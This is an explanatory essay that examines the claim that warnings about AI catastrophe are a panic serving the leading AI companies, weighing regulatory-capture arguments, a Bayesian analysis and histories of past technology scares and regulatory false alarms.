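# Technology panics and the claim that warnings about AI serve the leading companies

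## What is being claimed when AI warnings are called a panic that serves big companies?

Academics, campaigners, people who have quit AI companies and the people who run those companies have all warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a public statement that compared the risk with nuclear war and pandemics (Business Insider, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears*, 2023), and all three continued to build the technology.

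People who dismiss the warnings usually give two reasons. The historical argument is that people have feared one new technology after another, that little of what they feared happened, and that the same will probably be true of AI. The interest argument is that the companies spreading the fear profit from the rules it brings, so nobody should take their word for it. Critics often combine the two arguments in a single sentence, which mixes up three separate questions: whether a warning is true, whether the person giving it profits, and whether the rules that follow are any good.

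### The terms

Stanley Cohen popularized the sociological term "moral panic" in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of how the British press, police and courts reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. The psychologist Amy Orben summarizes his account in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Concern grows rapidly that a person, group or thing severely threatens a society's values. Editors, politicians, clergy and other respected people denounce it and propose remedies, and eventually the alarm fades or disappears from view. A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology, such as the radio or the smartphone.

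That sequence can occur however large or small the threat really is. In 1994, two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, made the idea more precise by listing five marks of a moral panic. The first is concern, meaning heightened worry about some group and what it does. The second is hostility towards that group, whose members come to seem like enemies of respectable society. The third is consensus, across at least a sizeable part of the public, that the threat is real and serious. The fourth is disproportion, meaning the worry far exceeds the actual harm. The fifth is volatility, meaning the alarm flares up suddenly and tends to die down just as suddenly.

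A poll could measure concern and consensus about AI, and a newspaper archive would show hostility and volatility, without anyone knowing how AI works. But to show that the worry is disproportionate, one has to know the size of the harm, which is in dispute. Anyone who calls the alarm over AI a moral panic is therefore taking a position on the danger and needs to give evidence for it.

Orben notes that moral panics mostly focus on groups without much power, such as children, immigrants or women. The alarm over AI is directed at some of the richest companies in the world, and the heads of several of them have joined in. Critics see this departure from the usual pattern as a clue, and so they discuss the warnings in economic terms rather than as a panic.

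An incumbent is an established company that already holds a large share of its market. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Entry-barrier capture produces rules that incumbents can bear but smaller rivals cannot, while weakening capture produces weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. People who accuse AI companies of capture differ in which kind they mean, and the difference follows their politics fairly closely.

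### Critics who fear too much regulation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the two arguments in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) wrote that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He then used the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban on moral grounds and smugglers made a fortune from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in the danger of AI ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more inside a government-approved cartel that shut out start-ups and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

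Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, and he used banking as his example. After the crash of 2008, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the same banks grew much larger. One case of growth after a law does not show that the law caused it, and he did not compare the banks' growth with what would have happened without the law. His firm, a16z, has since repeated the charge against advocacy groups in *The Precautionary Empire*.

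Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a blunter accusation at the end of October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider reported that he was particularly worried governments would respond by requiring a licence to develop AI. Andreessen had allowed that some people sincerely believe the warnings and are exploited by others, but Ng accused companies of stirring up the fear on purpose.

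Two years later, David Sacks, then President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge against Anthropic. He was replying on X on 14 October 2025 to an essay, published that month, in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

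Amodei addressed the effect on small companies by saying that Anthropic had not backed SB 53, a Californian law that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols, until it exempted all but the biggest labs. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which reported the exchange, was scornful of both sides. It said many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that Clark's talk of danger was self-serving, but that the accusation would be more persuasive from somebody without business interests of his own.

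The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has made the most careful version of this argument. Its analysis of "AI technopanics" grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It argues that capture can happen without a conspiracy. Advocates persuade lawmakers to see AI mainly as a source of harm, lawmakers who lack technical knowledge turn to the industry for help with drafting, and the industry steers the details. It might, for instance, get the legal categories drawn so that other firms bear the costs. R Street says a company would do this because it fears harsher rules if it stays out of the process, and because intense competition puts its profits at risk. As evidence of that competition, it reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80 per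 cent since 2023. R Street would prefer private arrangements such as insurance and voluntary standards, "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks.

The argument returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei then published an essay urging companies and the US government to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models, and Altman agreed. Ng told Bloomberg TV that the extinction scenario was "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He accepted that AI carries real risks, including cyberattacks, and wanted the industry to treat them as engineering problems. The investor Steve Eisman, who made money by predicting the 2008 crash, told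 CNBC that the companies had "no moats around their business whatsoever" and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

Sacks, by now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, took a different line in a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman, and if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. He argued that they had business reasons to do so anyway, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable products. If they refused, he said, everyone would know that the talk of pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

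That is a weak test, though most versions of the claim offer none. A company that sincerely fears the technology might still refuse to slow down alone, because it expects a less careful competitor to take its place, and ask instead for a rule that binds everybody. A company seeking a cartel would do the same. Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI form a duopoly with a widening lead, so they could slow down together without losing much. If he is right about the lead, their refusal would be evidence against their sincerity. Eisman and R Street allege the same motive but trace it to the opposite kind of market. Eisman says the companies have no moats and R Street describes a crowded market, and in either case a company could not safely slow down.

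*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an October 2026 column in The American Conservative, makes a version of the charge that does not depend on bad faith. It allows that Amodei may well have some benevolent intentions, but argues that heavy rules would still crush young companies that cannot pay for compliance.

### Critics who fear too little

On the left, the same suspicion leads to nearly the opposite complaint. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the European watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (17 April 2026). He starts from a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette makers decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by saying "more research is needed". That response served them, and later other industries, for decades. He argues that AI companies do something new by bringing up hypothetical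 future catastrophes, which makes the present damage look small and the companies look like the only people able to control what they have built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Policy papers from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and the talks covered discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating warnings of extinction and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. This sequence fits a strategy of diversion, but it fits equally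 well with politicians reacting to ChatGPT, which had come out in late 2022 and changed what many people thought AI could do. Kayser-Bril has no document that shows intent, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

Several writers took up this distraction claim in autumn 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, argued that grand visions help the industry hide weak finances and resist demands for regulation. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also from that autumn, objected less to the probabilities of catastrophe than to whom journalists ask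 for them. It said journalists listen in awe to employees of AI companies but give outside critics such as the linguist Emily Bender a slot as the sceptic. Surveys can test whether catastrophic warnings reduce concern for present harms.

Free-market critics expect the warnings to lead to heavy rules that only large companies can afford to follow, while critics of corporate power expect voluntary pledges and a weakened statute. Both could be right about the same law only if it burdened newcomers while doing little about the harms that established firms already cause. Such a law is possible, but someone would have to identify an example.

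A person can distrust the AI companies and still take the danger seriously. On 14 September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should "take them seriously that the technology they are building is dangerous" and demand strict regulation. Two days later, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needed no regulation, and warned against leaving regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI.

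### Five steps

Taken apart, the full claim runs like this:

1. Past fears of new technology were mostly wrong.
2. The people who warn about AI profit from the warnings.
3. They warn because they profit.
4. The rules that result shut out rivals.
5. Therefore the warning is false.

Different evidence is relevant to each claim. Testing whether past fears were mostly wrong means counting them, and the result depends on who makes the list. Andreessen relied on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about technology. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

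Whether people profit from warning about AI depends on their shares, salaries and sales, and has to be assessed separately for each kind of warner. A chief executive with a large holding has different financial interests from Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he resigned, according to the blogger Scott Alexander. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes three motives that critics ascribe to the companies: to advertise the product's power, to distract from present harms, and to capture regulators. He calls all three stories "clearly false".

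Alexander's best evidence concerns motive, where evidence is scarce. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a recorded discussion about the danger of superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. He can hardly have invented the worry to sell Anthropic's products. But he could sincerely believe in the danger and still favour the remedy that suits his company, so the transcript is stronger evidence about his sincerity than about his current proposals. Alexander also relies on experts without company ties, and he includes Geoffrey Hinton among them while acknowledging that Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

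To judge whether the rules shut out rivals, one has to read the specific laws and see who must comply and how much it costs them.

Now suppose that the first four statements are all true. The fifth still does not follow, and a little probability shows why. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the company warns of it". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the odds on D after hearing the warning:

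odds of D given W = (prior odds of D) × (probability of W if D is true ÷ probability of W if D is false)

A company that warns purely for profit would warn whether or not the danger existed. The two probabilities in the fraction are then equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The interest argument is right that such a warning is worthless as evidence of the danger, but the warning is not evidence against the danger either.

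The historical argument does affect the prior probability that the warnings are sound. Suppose, for illustration, that one past alarm in ten proved sound and that the alarm over AI resembles the others. The chance that it is sound then starts at 10 per cent, and ignoring everything the companies say does not lower it. Few people would call a one-in-ten chance of extinction a false alarm. The fourth statement, about rivals, does not affect this probability. A maker of fire doors may lobby for a strict fire code and ruin its smaller competitors by doing so, but this is not evidence of how often buildings burn.

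Kayser-Bril's history suggests one way to rescue the inference. Cigarette makers denied the harm their product did, and the nuclear industry, he says, always played down the risk of disaster. If companies with truly dangerous products typically keep quiet, then a company that advertises the danger probably doesn't have such a product, the fraction falls below 1, and the warning is evidence against the danger. This argument is reasonable, but it needs a premise that is not among the four, namely that an AI company would be less likely to speak up if the danger were real than if it were not. The tobacco companies were denying harm from a product already on sale, and they had lawsuits and lost customers to fear. Much of the AI warning is about systems that nobody has built yet, and a company risks far less by admitting to those dangers.

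The more careful critics do not infer the last step from the other four. R Street takes no position on the size of the danger. Andreessen wrote that it was not enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives". He argued separately that the warning is false because AI is code without goals or life, and because believers in the danger propose no testable hypothesis. Those arguments need answers regardless of who profits. About a page later he did question motives, saying that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". In his reported remarks, Eisman went from the missing moats to "this whole Terminator thing is garbage" without giving an argument to connect them.

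Sacks acknowledged to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The argument that AI warnings serve the companies' interests is strongest when outsiders can't check the warnings. A company's motives matter little if it publishes a test that others can repeat. But when it describes an unreleased model that no outsider has examined, the public has only the company's word, and its financial reason to exaggerate is a good reason to want an independent examination.

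## What happened in earlier panics over new technology?

People who say that earlier fears of technology came to nothing rarely describe how those fears ended. Three of the best-known cases come from the United States in the twentieth century, when people worried about children's exposure to radio thrillers, comic books and violence on television. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, had a very different fear.

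### Radio

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and the children in them listened for one to three hours a day, according to figures Orben collected. People now remember the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast, but parents argued for much longer about the crime and adventure serials their children loved. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed magazines and journals from the 1930s and 1940s and found that these "thrillers" were among radio's most publicized controversies.

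TIME reported that a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, complained that children's radio programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". They took their case to Teachers College at Columbia University and polled their children, who disagreed with them about most programmes. One child asked for "a blood-curdling murder". In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote of radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She added that the cinema, the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback had each alarmed parents in much the same way, so the observation that these fears come in cycles is at least ninety years old.

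In *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime*, Preston (1941), a paediatrician in San Francisco, studied 120 boys and 80 girls aged 6 to 16, all physically and mentally normal. Each child answered an "emotional inventory" designed to detect maladjustment, and a parent supplied a full history. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and that many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of them were more nervous and fearful, and they ate and slept worse. This comparison can't establish whether thrillers made children nervous or nervous children sought out thrillers. Preston was also hardly neutral, since by her own account she began the work after being startled many times by the terror that films and radio inspired in children.

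John DeBoer, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the effect. TIME's *Measured Thrills* reported that he questioned 738 schoolchildren, had observers watch 486 of them listening, and attached 148 to a modified lie detector that recorded breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the electrical resistance of the skin. He found that children often reacted violently. But a racing pulse shows only that a child is excited, and the programmes were meant to excite children.

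Experts disagreed about whether crime programmes harmed children. After the war, TIME reported that Wayne Coy, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had cited a survey of more than 300 paediatricians, psychologists and other specialists in which 90 per cent thought the programmes had a bad psychological effect on children. But the experts Dennis found in popular magazines and newspapers mostly called the thrillers harmless, or even good for children, because psychoanalytic theory at the time held that a fright could release pent-up emotion. These experts had little more research to support them than the worried ones did. Psychologists did not study the effects of media violence much until the early 1960s, when people were already worrying about television instead.

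In a pamphlet for parents, Josette Frank (1949) of the same Child Study Association predicted that people would learn to use radio, films and comics "as we have learned to use books". That is roughly what happened with radio. But people lost interest in Preston's claim before anyone had tested it properly.

### Comic books

In the early 1950s American publishers regularly put out more than 600 comic books and sold almost a billion copies a year. Teachers, librarians, judges, police officers and parents' associations had been attacking comics since the 1940s. The loudest critic was Fredric Wertham, a German-born psychiatrist in New York who treated children whom schools and courts had labelled delinquent. He noticed that nearly all of them read comics, but so did more than 90 per cent of American children, which made the observation almost worthless as evidence of what caused delinquency.

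In *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham (1954) argued that crime comics corrupted children. He counted any comic that depicted crime as a crime comic, including those set in the jungle, the Wild West or "the realm of supermen", so his definition covered almost the whole industry. The front matter described the book as "thoroughly documented by facts and cases", but it had no citations or bibliography. Wertham opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger children.

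The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the *New York Times*, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency the same year. About 200 children wrote to the senators in defence of their comics, and some pointed out that adults called Poe and Shakespeare good literature even though their works had murders too. The publishers chose to police themselves by forming a trade association and setting up the Comics Code Authority, whose rules covered everything from drug use to respect for authority. According to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), from CBLDF, a group that campaigns for comics, the code all but destroyed the horror, crime and adventure genres.

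Few researchers could see Wertham's papers at the Library of Congress until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, was one of the first to go through them. She was looking for the many letters from librarians that Wertham seemed to say he had received. She found perhaps a dozen, and she also noticed that the case notes did not match the book. She published her findings in 2012, and University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* describes several of the cases:

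- Wertham linked a 13-year-old boy's sexual abuse of another boy to *Batman*. His notes recorded that the boy preferred *Superman* and war comics, and that the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham left out both facts.
- A 15-year-old called Carlisle told Wertham that one comic was instructive about burglary. In the book his words come from what appear to be five different boys. Wertham did not print Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery "in the movies".
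- Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, aged 13, and did not mention her reading disability, her gang or the fact that she had run away. He had never met her.

*Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (Tilley, 2019) gives another example. Wertham claimed that an 11-year-old, having learned contempt for the law from comics, shot at a policeman with a pellet gun. The clinic's notes show that another boy fired the gun. The child Wertham described was 12 and did not own a pellet gun. He told his psychiatrist, who was not Wertham, that he liked Captain Marvel because the heroes "always fight the bad guys".

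In an article for Boing Boing (2013), Tilley acknowledged that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered and that he was not solely responsible for what happened to the industry. Her work shows that he was an unreliable source, but it doesn't establish that comics were harmless. Even accurate case notes could not have settled whether they were, because Wertham had no comparable group of children who did not read comics. Orben adds that adolescent aggression remained a major problem after the restrictions on comics, which suggests that comics were not its main cause. Tilley's correction came 58 years after Wertham's book, too late to help the publishers.

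### Television violence

In June 1968, days after the assassination of Robert Kennedy, President Lyndon Johnson set up the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence. One of its task forces studied the mass media and in November 1969 delivered a staff report, which the Commission published without endorsing. Orben quotes the task force's conclusion that television violence was "one major contributory factor" in American violence. She objects that good evidence was lacking and that important earlier research contradicted this conclusion. Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues had found that television did not make children more aggressive or dominate their lives.

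Such findings did little to calm the critics. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals against the "intellectual trap" of playing down television's effects merely because the literature lacked straightforward, statistically validated research. The warning has some merit, since weak research can miss a real effect. But anyone who follows it consistently can never be reassured by a study that finds no effect.

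The task force's preface makes a more modest case than Orben's quotation suggests. Its staff wrote that violent behaviour usually results from several social forces, some of them undoubtedly more important than television. They thought that proof strong enough to convict a criminal was rarely, if ever, available for questions about human behaviour, and that broadcasters should base their decisions on the weight of the evidence and the possible harm.

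They were much harsher about the broadcasters, who since 1954 had answered public concern by saying there was no conclusive evidence and promising to pay for research. By October 1967 the industry had sponsored only what the staff called an insignificant amount. Its representatives then said the question could not be researched. The cigarette makers in Kayser-Bril's history had also answered critics by calling for more research. The broadcasters may have been right about television, but they profited from the doubt and did little to resolve it.

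Researchers later found that the effects of television varied a good deal and depended on what children watched. The fear of media violence then shifted to video games, again without a settled answer about television.

### Why the cycle repeats

Orben had been studying social media for four years when she found a 1941 paper on radio addiction while looking for quotations for her doctoral thesis. She recalled on the ITIF podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* that she could have replaced "radio" with "social media" throughout the paper. Her explanation of these panics has four stages, and she named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

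1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads until it takes up a noticeable part of children's time. Many people believe that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it, a view called technological determinism. When some social problem grows at the same time, such as youth crime in the 1950s or teenage depression in the 2010s, they blame the new technology for it.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry. They can also avoid harder subjects, and Orben told the podcast that British politicians found it easier to blame technology for poor adolescent mental health than to discuss cuts to youth and health services. They then ask scientists to find the solution and pay for the research.
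3. **Reinvention of the wheel.** Researchers have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again. They first ask whether the whole technology harms all children. Years later they reach better questions about which children, which content and which uses, and by then a new technology is spreading and the work restarts. Journals and newspapers also prefer results that show harm to results that show nothing.
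4. **No progress, new panic.** The evidence arrives too late to guide policy. The next technology draws away public attention, and everyone largely forgets the earlier research.

Rob Atkinson, who presented the podcast and runs ITIF, a technology policy think tank, described a similar cycle, but his ends with people realizing that the technology is "not perfect, but certainly okay". In Orben's fourth stage, people simply move on. She writes that evidence did not relieve society's concerns in any of her cases. Her cycle would run the same way for a harmless technology as for a moderately harmful one that people got used to, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them.

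Orben does not think that politicians should wait for certainty. In the same article she used an argument from David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, that nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, and by the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. She suggested "science courts", panels of experts who would have to recommend a policy before the evidence was complete, while other researchers watched the results and corrected mistakes. She also wrote that truly harmful technologies might not have been invented yet, but that it was "just a matter of time until they are".

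Five years later, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University published *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* in *Science* (Orben and Matias, 2025). The article begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her suicide to depression and the negative effects of online content, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technology does harm.

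The two researchers argue, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, that a second loop can run inside the first. Technology companies spend too little studying the safety of their products, which leaves the work to independent scientists who have less money and cannot get the companies' data. Those scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments find it hard to regulate, and companies that face little regulation have little reason to pay for safety research. The researchers say some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence, which those executives also decline to pay for.

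Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms, like the existing ones for polluted waterways and vehicle crashes. They also propose requiring only "minimum viable evidence" before researchers test a remedy, and even less if a company has obstructed research. Researchers would then probably test some remedies for products that turn out to be harmless, but a small test does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

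In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on evidence on benefits and harms of social media*, Orben said scientists broadly agreed that more should be done to keep children safe online, but that there was no strong evidence on whether banning social media for certain ages works. She was helping to run a randomized trial in Bradford schools of a social media curfew and a daily one-hour limit.

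The harms of social media are still disputed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, including Orben, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) claims there is "overwhelming evidence" of direct harms such as sextortion and cyberbullying. If that chapter is right, at least part of the most recent alarm on Orben's list was justified.

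### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and north of England broke machines, often at night, and signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers objected to employers who used wide knitting frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who hired people without an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were threatened by machines that could do the work with far fewer men, and in Lancashire the power loom threatened the handloom weavers. These workers could see the danger in their wages and in the machines their employers were buying, without a doctor or newspaper having to persuade them of it.

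The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. The movement died out after a last burst of attacks in 1816.

Total employment in Britain grew over the following decades, and the new mills hired many people, including many women and children on low pay. But the croppers' trade disappeared, and the handloom weavers' earnings collapsed. The Luddites feared for their own livelihoods, and many of them were right. People who cite them as an example of foolish fear are usually answering a different question, whether machines would make the whole country poorer or leave it without jobs.

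### Which fears people remember

The American cases justify some suspicion of alarms about children's entertainment. Doctors with good credentials made strong claims on poor evidence, politicians had reasons to repeat them, and the claims were corrected late or never. Preston's example is a reason to be wary of claims that a new app is addicting most teenagers. But the fears about radio and comics concerned gradual damage to children's minds and morals. The fear that an AI system might help somebody make a weapon or escape its developers' control involves a different mechanism and different evidence. The Luddites' experience is closer to present worries about jobs, and it offers little comfort to people whose jobs are at risk.

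A longer list of cases would not necessarily help, because it matters how someone chose them. On the podcast, Atkinson recommended the Pessimists Archive, the collection Andreessen relied on, as "really funny and really insightful". Old alarms about bicycles and novels are funny because readers know that nothing terrible happened. Few would laugh at an early warning about asbestos, and most people would classify it under public health rather than technology panics.

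Suppose people gave a hundred serious warnings about technology and thirty were right. A collector looking for amusing examples might pick twenty of the seventy that were wrong. Readers of the collection would see only failures, and they would see the same twenty if eighty of the hundred warnings had been right.

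## How often have past warnings been false alarms?

Nobody has a complete list of past warnings about technology, so nobody can say what share of them were false. Critics of health and environmental regulation have published long lists of scares that they believe led governments to act needlessly. The most thorough attempt at a count, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), gathered these alleged false alarms and checked them one by one.

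The study was meant to test a common objection to the precautionary principle, which is that governments following it will regulate a great many harmless things. The principle holds that governments may act against a serious suspected harm before scientists have proved it. Hansen and Tickner retold the study for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). The first volume in the same series, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), had covered 14 well-known hazards, including radiation and asbestos, and all of them were cases of missed warnings. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

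### Sorting 88 accusations

Hansen and his co-authors called a case a regulatory false positive if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Measures included bans, restrictions and warning labels, but not paying for more research. They took the phrase "high confidence" from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 per cent.

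They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, mostly in a handful of books and reports, one of which was presented as a review of "the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". For each case, they looked first for a verdict from an international panel such as the World Health Organization's, then for one from a national body. If they found neither, they read the journal articles themselves.

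| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | A hazard existed and people or nature came into contact with it | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
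| One risk traded for another | 6 | Removing the danger could create a different one | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted and the danger was not there | Saccharin |

Almost a third of the supposed false alarms were real risks, including acid rain, global warming and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. Anyone who relied on these lists in the 1990s would have dismissed some of the best-founded warnings of the time, which is a good reason to check the entries in any collection of failed alarms, including the Pessimists Archive.

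Nitrites show why some of the other cases are hard to classify. In the late 1970s scientists found that these preservatives could form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning, and nobody had a good substitute. The US Department of Agriculture let bacon producers keep using nitrites but made them use less and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Twenty years later cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite and was still protected against botulism. Critics listed this as a scare, but it looks more like a problem that was fixed fairly cheaply.

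### The four false positives

The most costly of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as experts knew, every new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two popular theories about flu cycles suggested that another was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

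The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme in December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million other people.

Officials had overlooked some warning signs. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. In Britain, researchers deliberately infected six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

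Hansen and Tickner still do not think the decision was obviously wrong, and their own figures help to show why. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. Suppose that vaccination could have prevented half the economic loss from another pandemic of that size. Leaving aside inflation and all the deaths, the programme would have been worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 11 per cent:

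$224 million ÷ (0.5 × $3.9 billion) ≈ 0.11

If the true chance was 20 per cent, the programme was a reasonable bet, even though it would look like a false alarm four times out of five. A warning of a 20 per cent chance isn't proved wrong when the danger doesn't arrive.

The other three did less damage:

- **Saccharin.** The United States required a warning label on this sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats did not seem to apply to people, and the government dropped the label.
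- **Food irradiation.** American regulators had allowed producers to sterilize canned bacon with radiation in 1963, but withdrew permission in 1968 after studies found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. A World Health Organization review in 1981 judged food treated with moderate doses safe to eat, and regulators began to approve more uses.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** A crop disease destroyed much of the American corn harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case it returned. It did return, but caused far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

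A flu virus and a crop disease are not new technologies, so only two of the 88 cases resemble what people usually call technology panics. Neither alarm was foolish when regulators acted on it, because both rested on animal experiments.

### Cox's objection

Later that year, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007). He called the idea of counting excellent but objected that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said the team had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. In one case, it took an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. By such criteria, he wrote, even a non-existent risk could count as real, which might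 explain why the team found so few false positives.

At least one case in the table supports him. The table lists a 1998 boil-water alert in Sydney, Australia, as a real risk. The authorities issued the alert after tests appeared to show huge numbers of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in the water supply of three million people. Researchers still disagree about whether the parasite was there or the laboratory had made mistakes, but they agree that illness did not rise.

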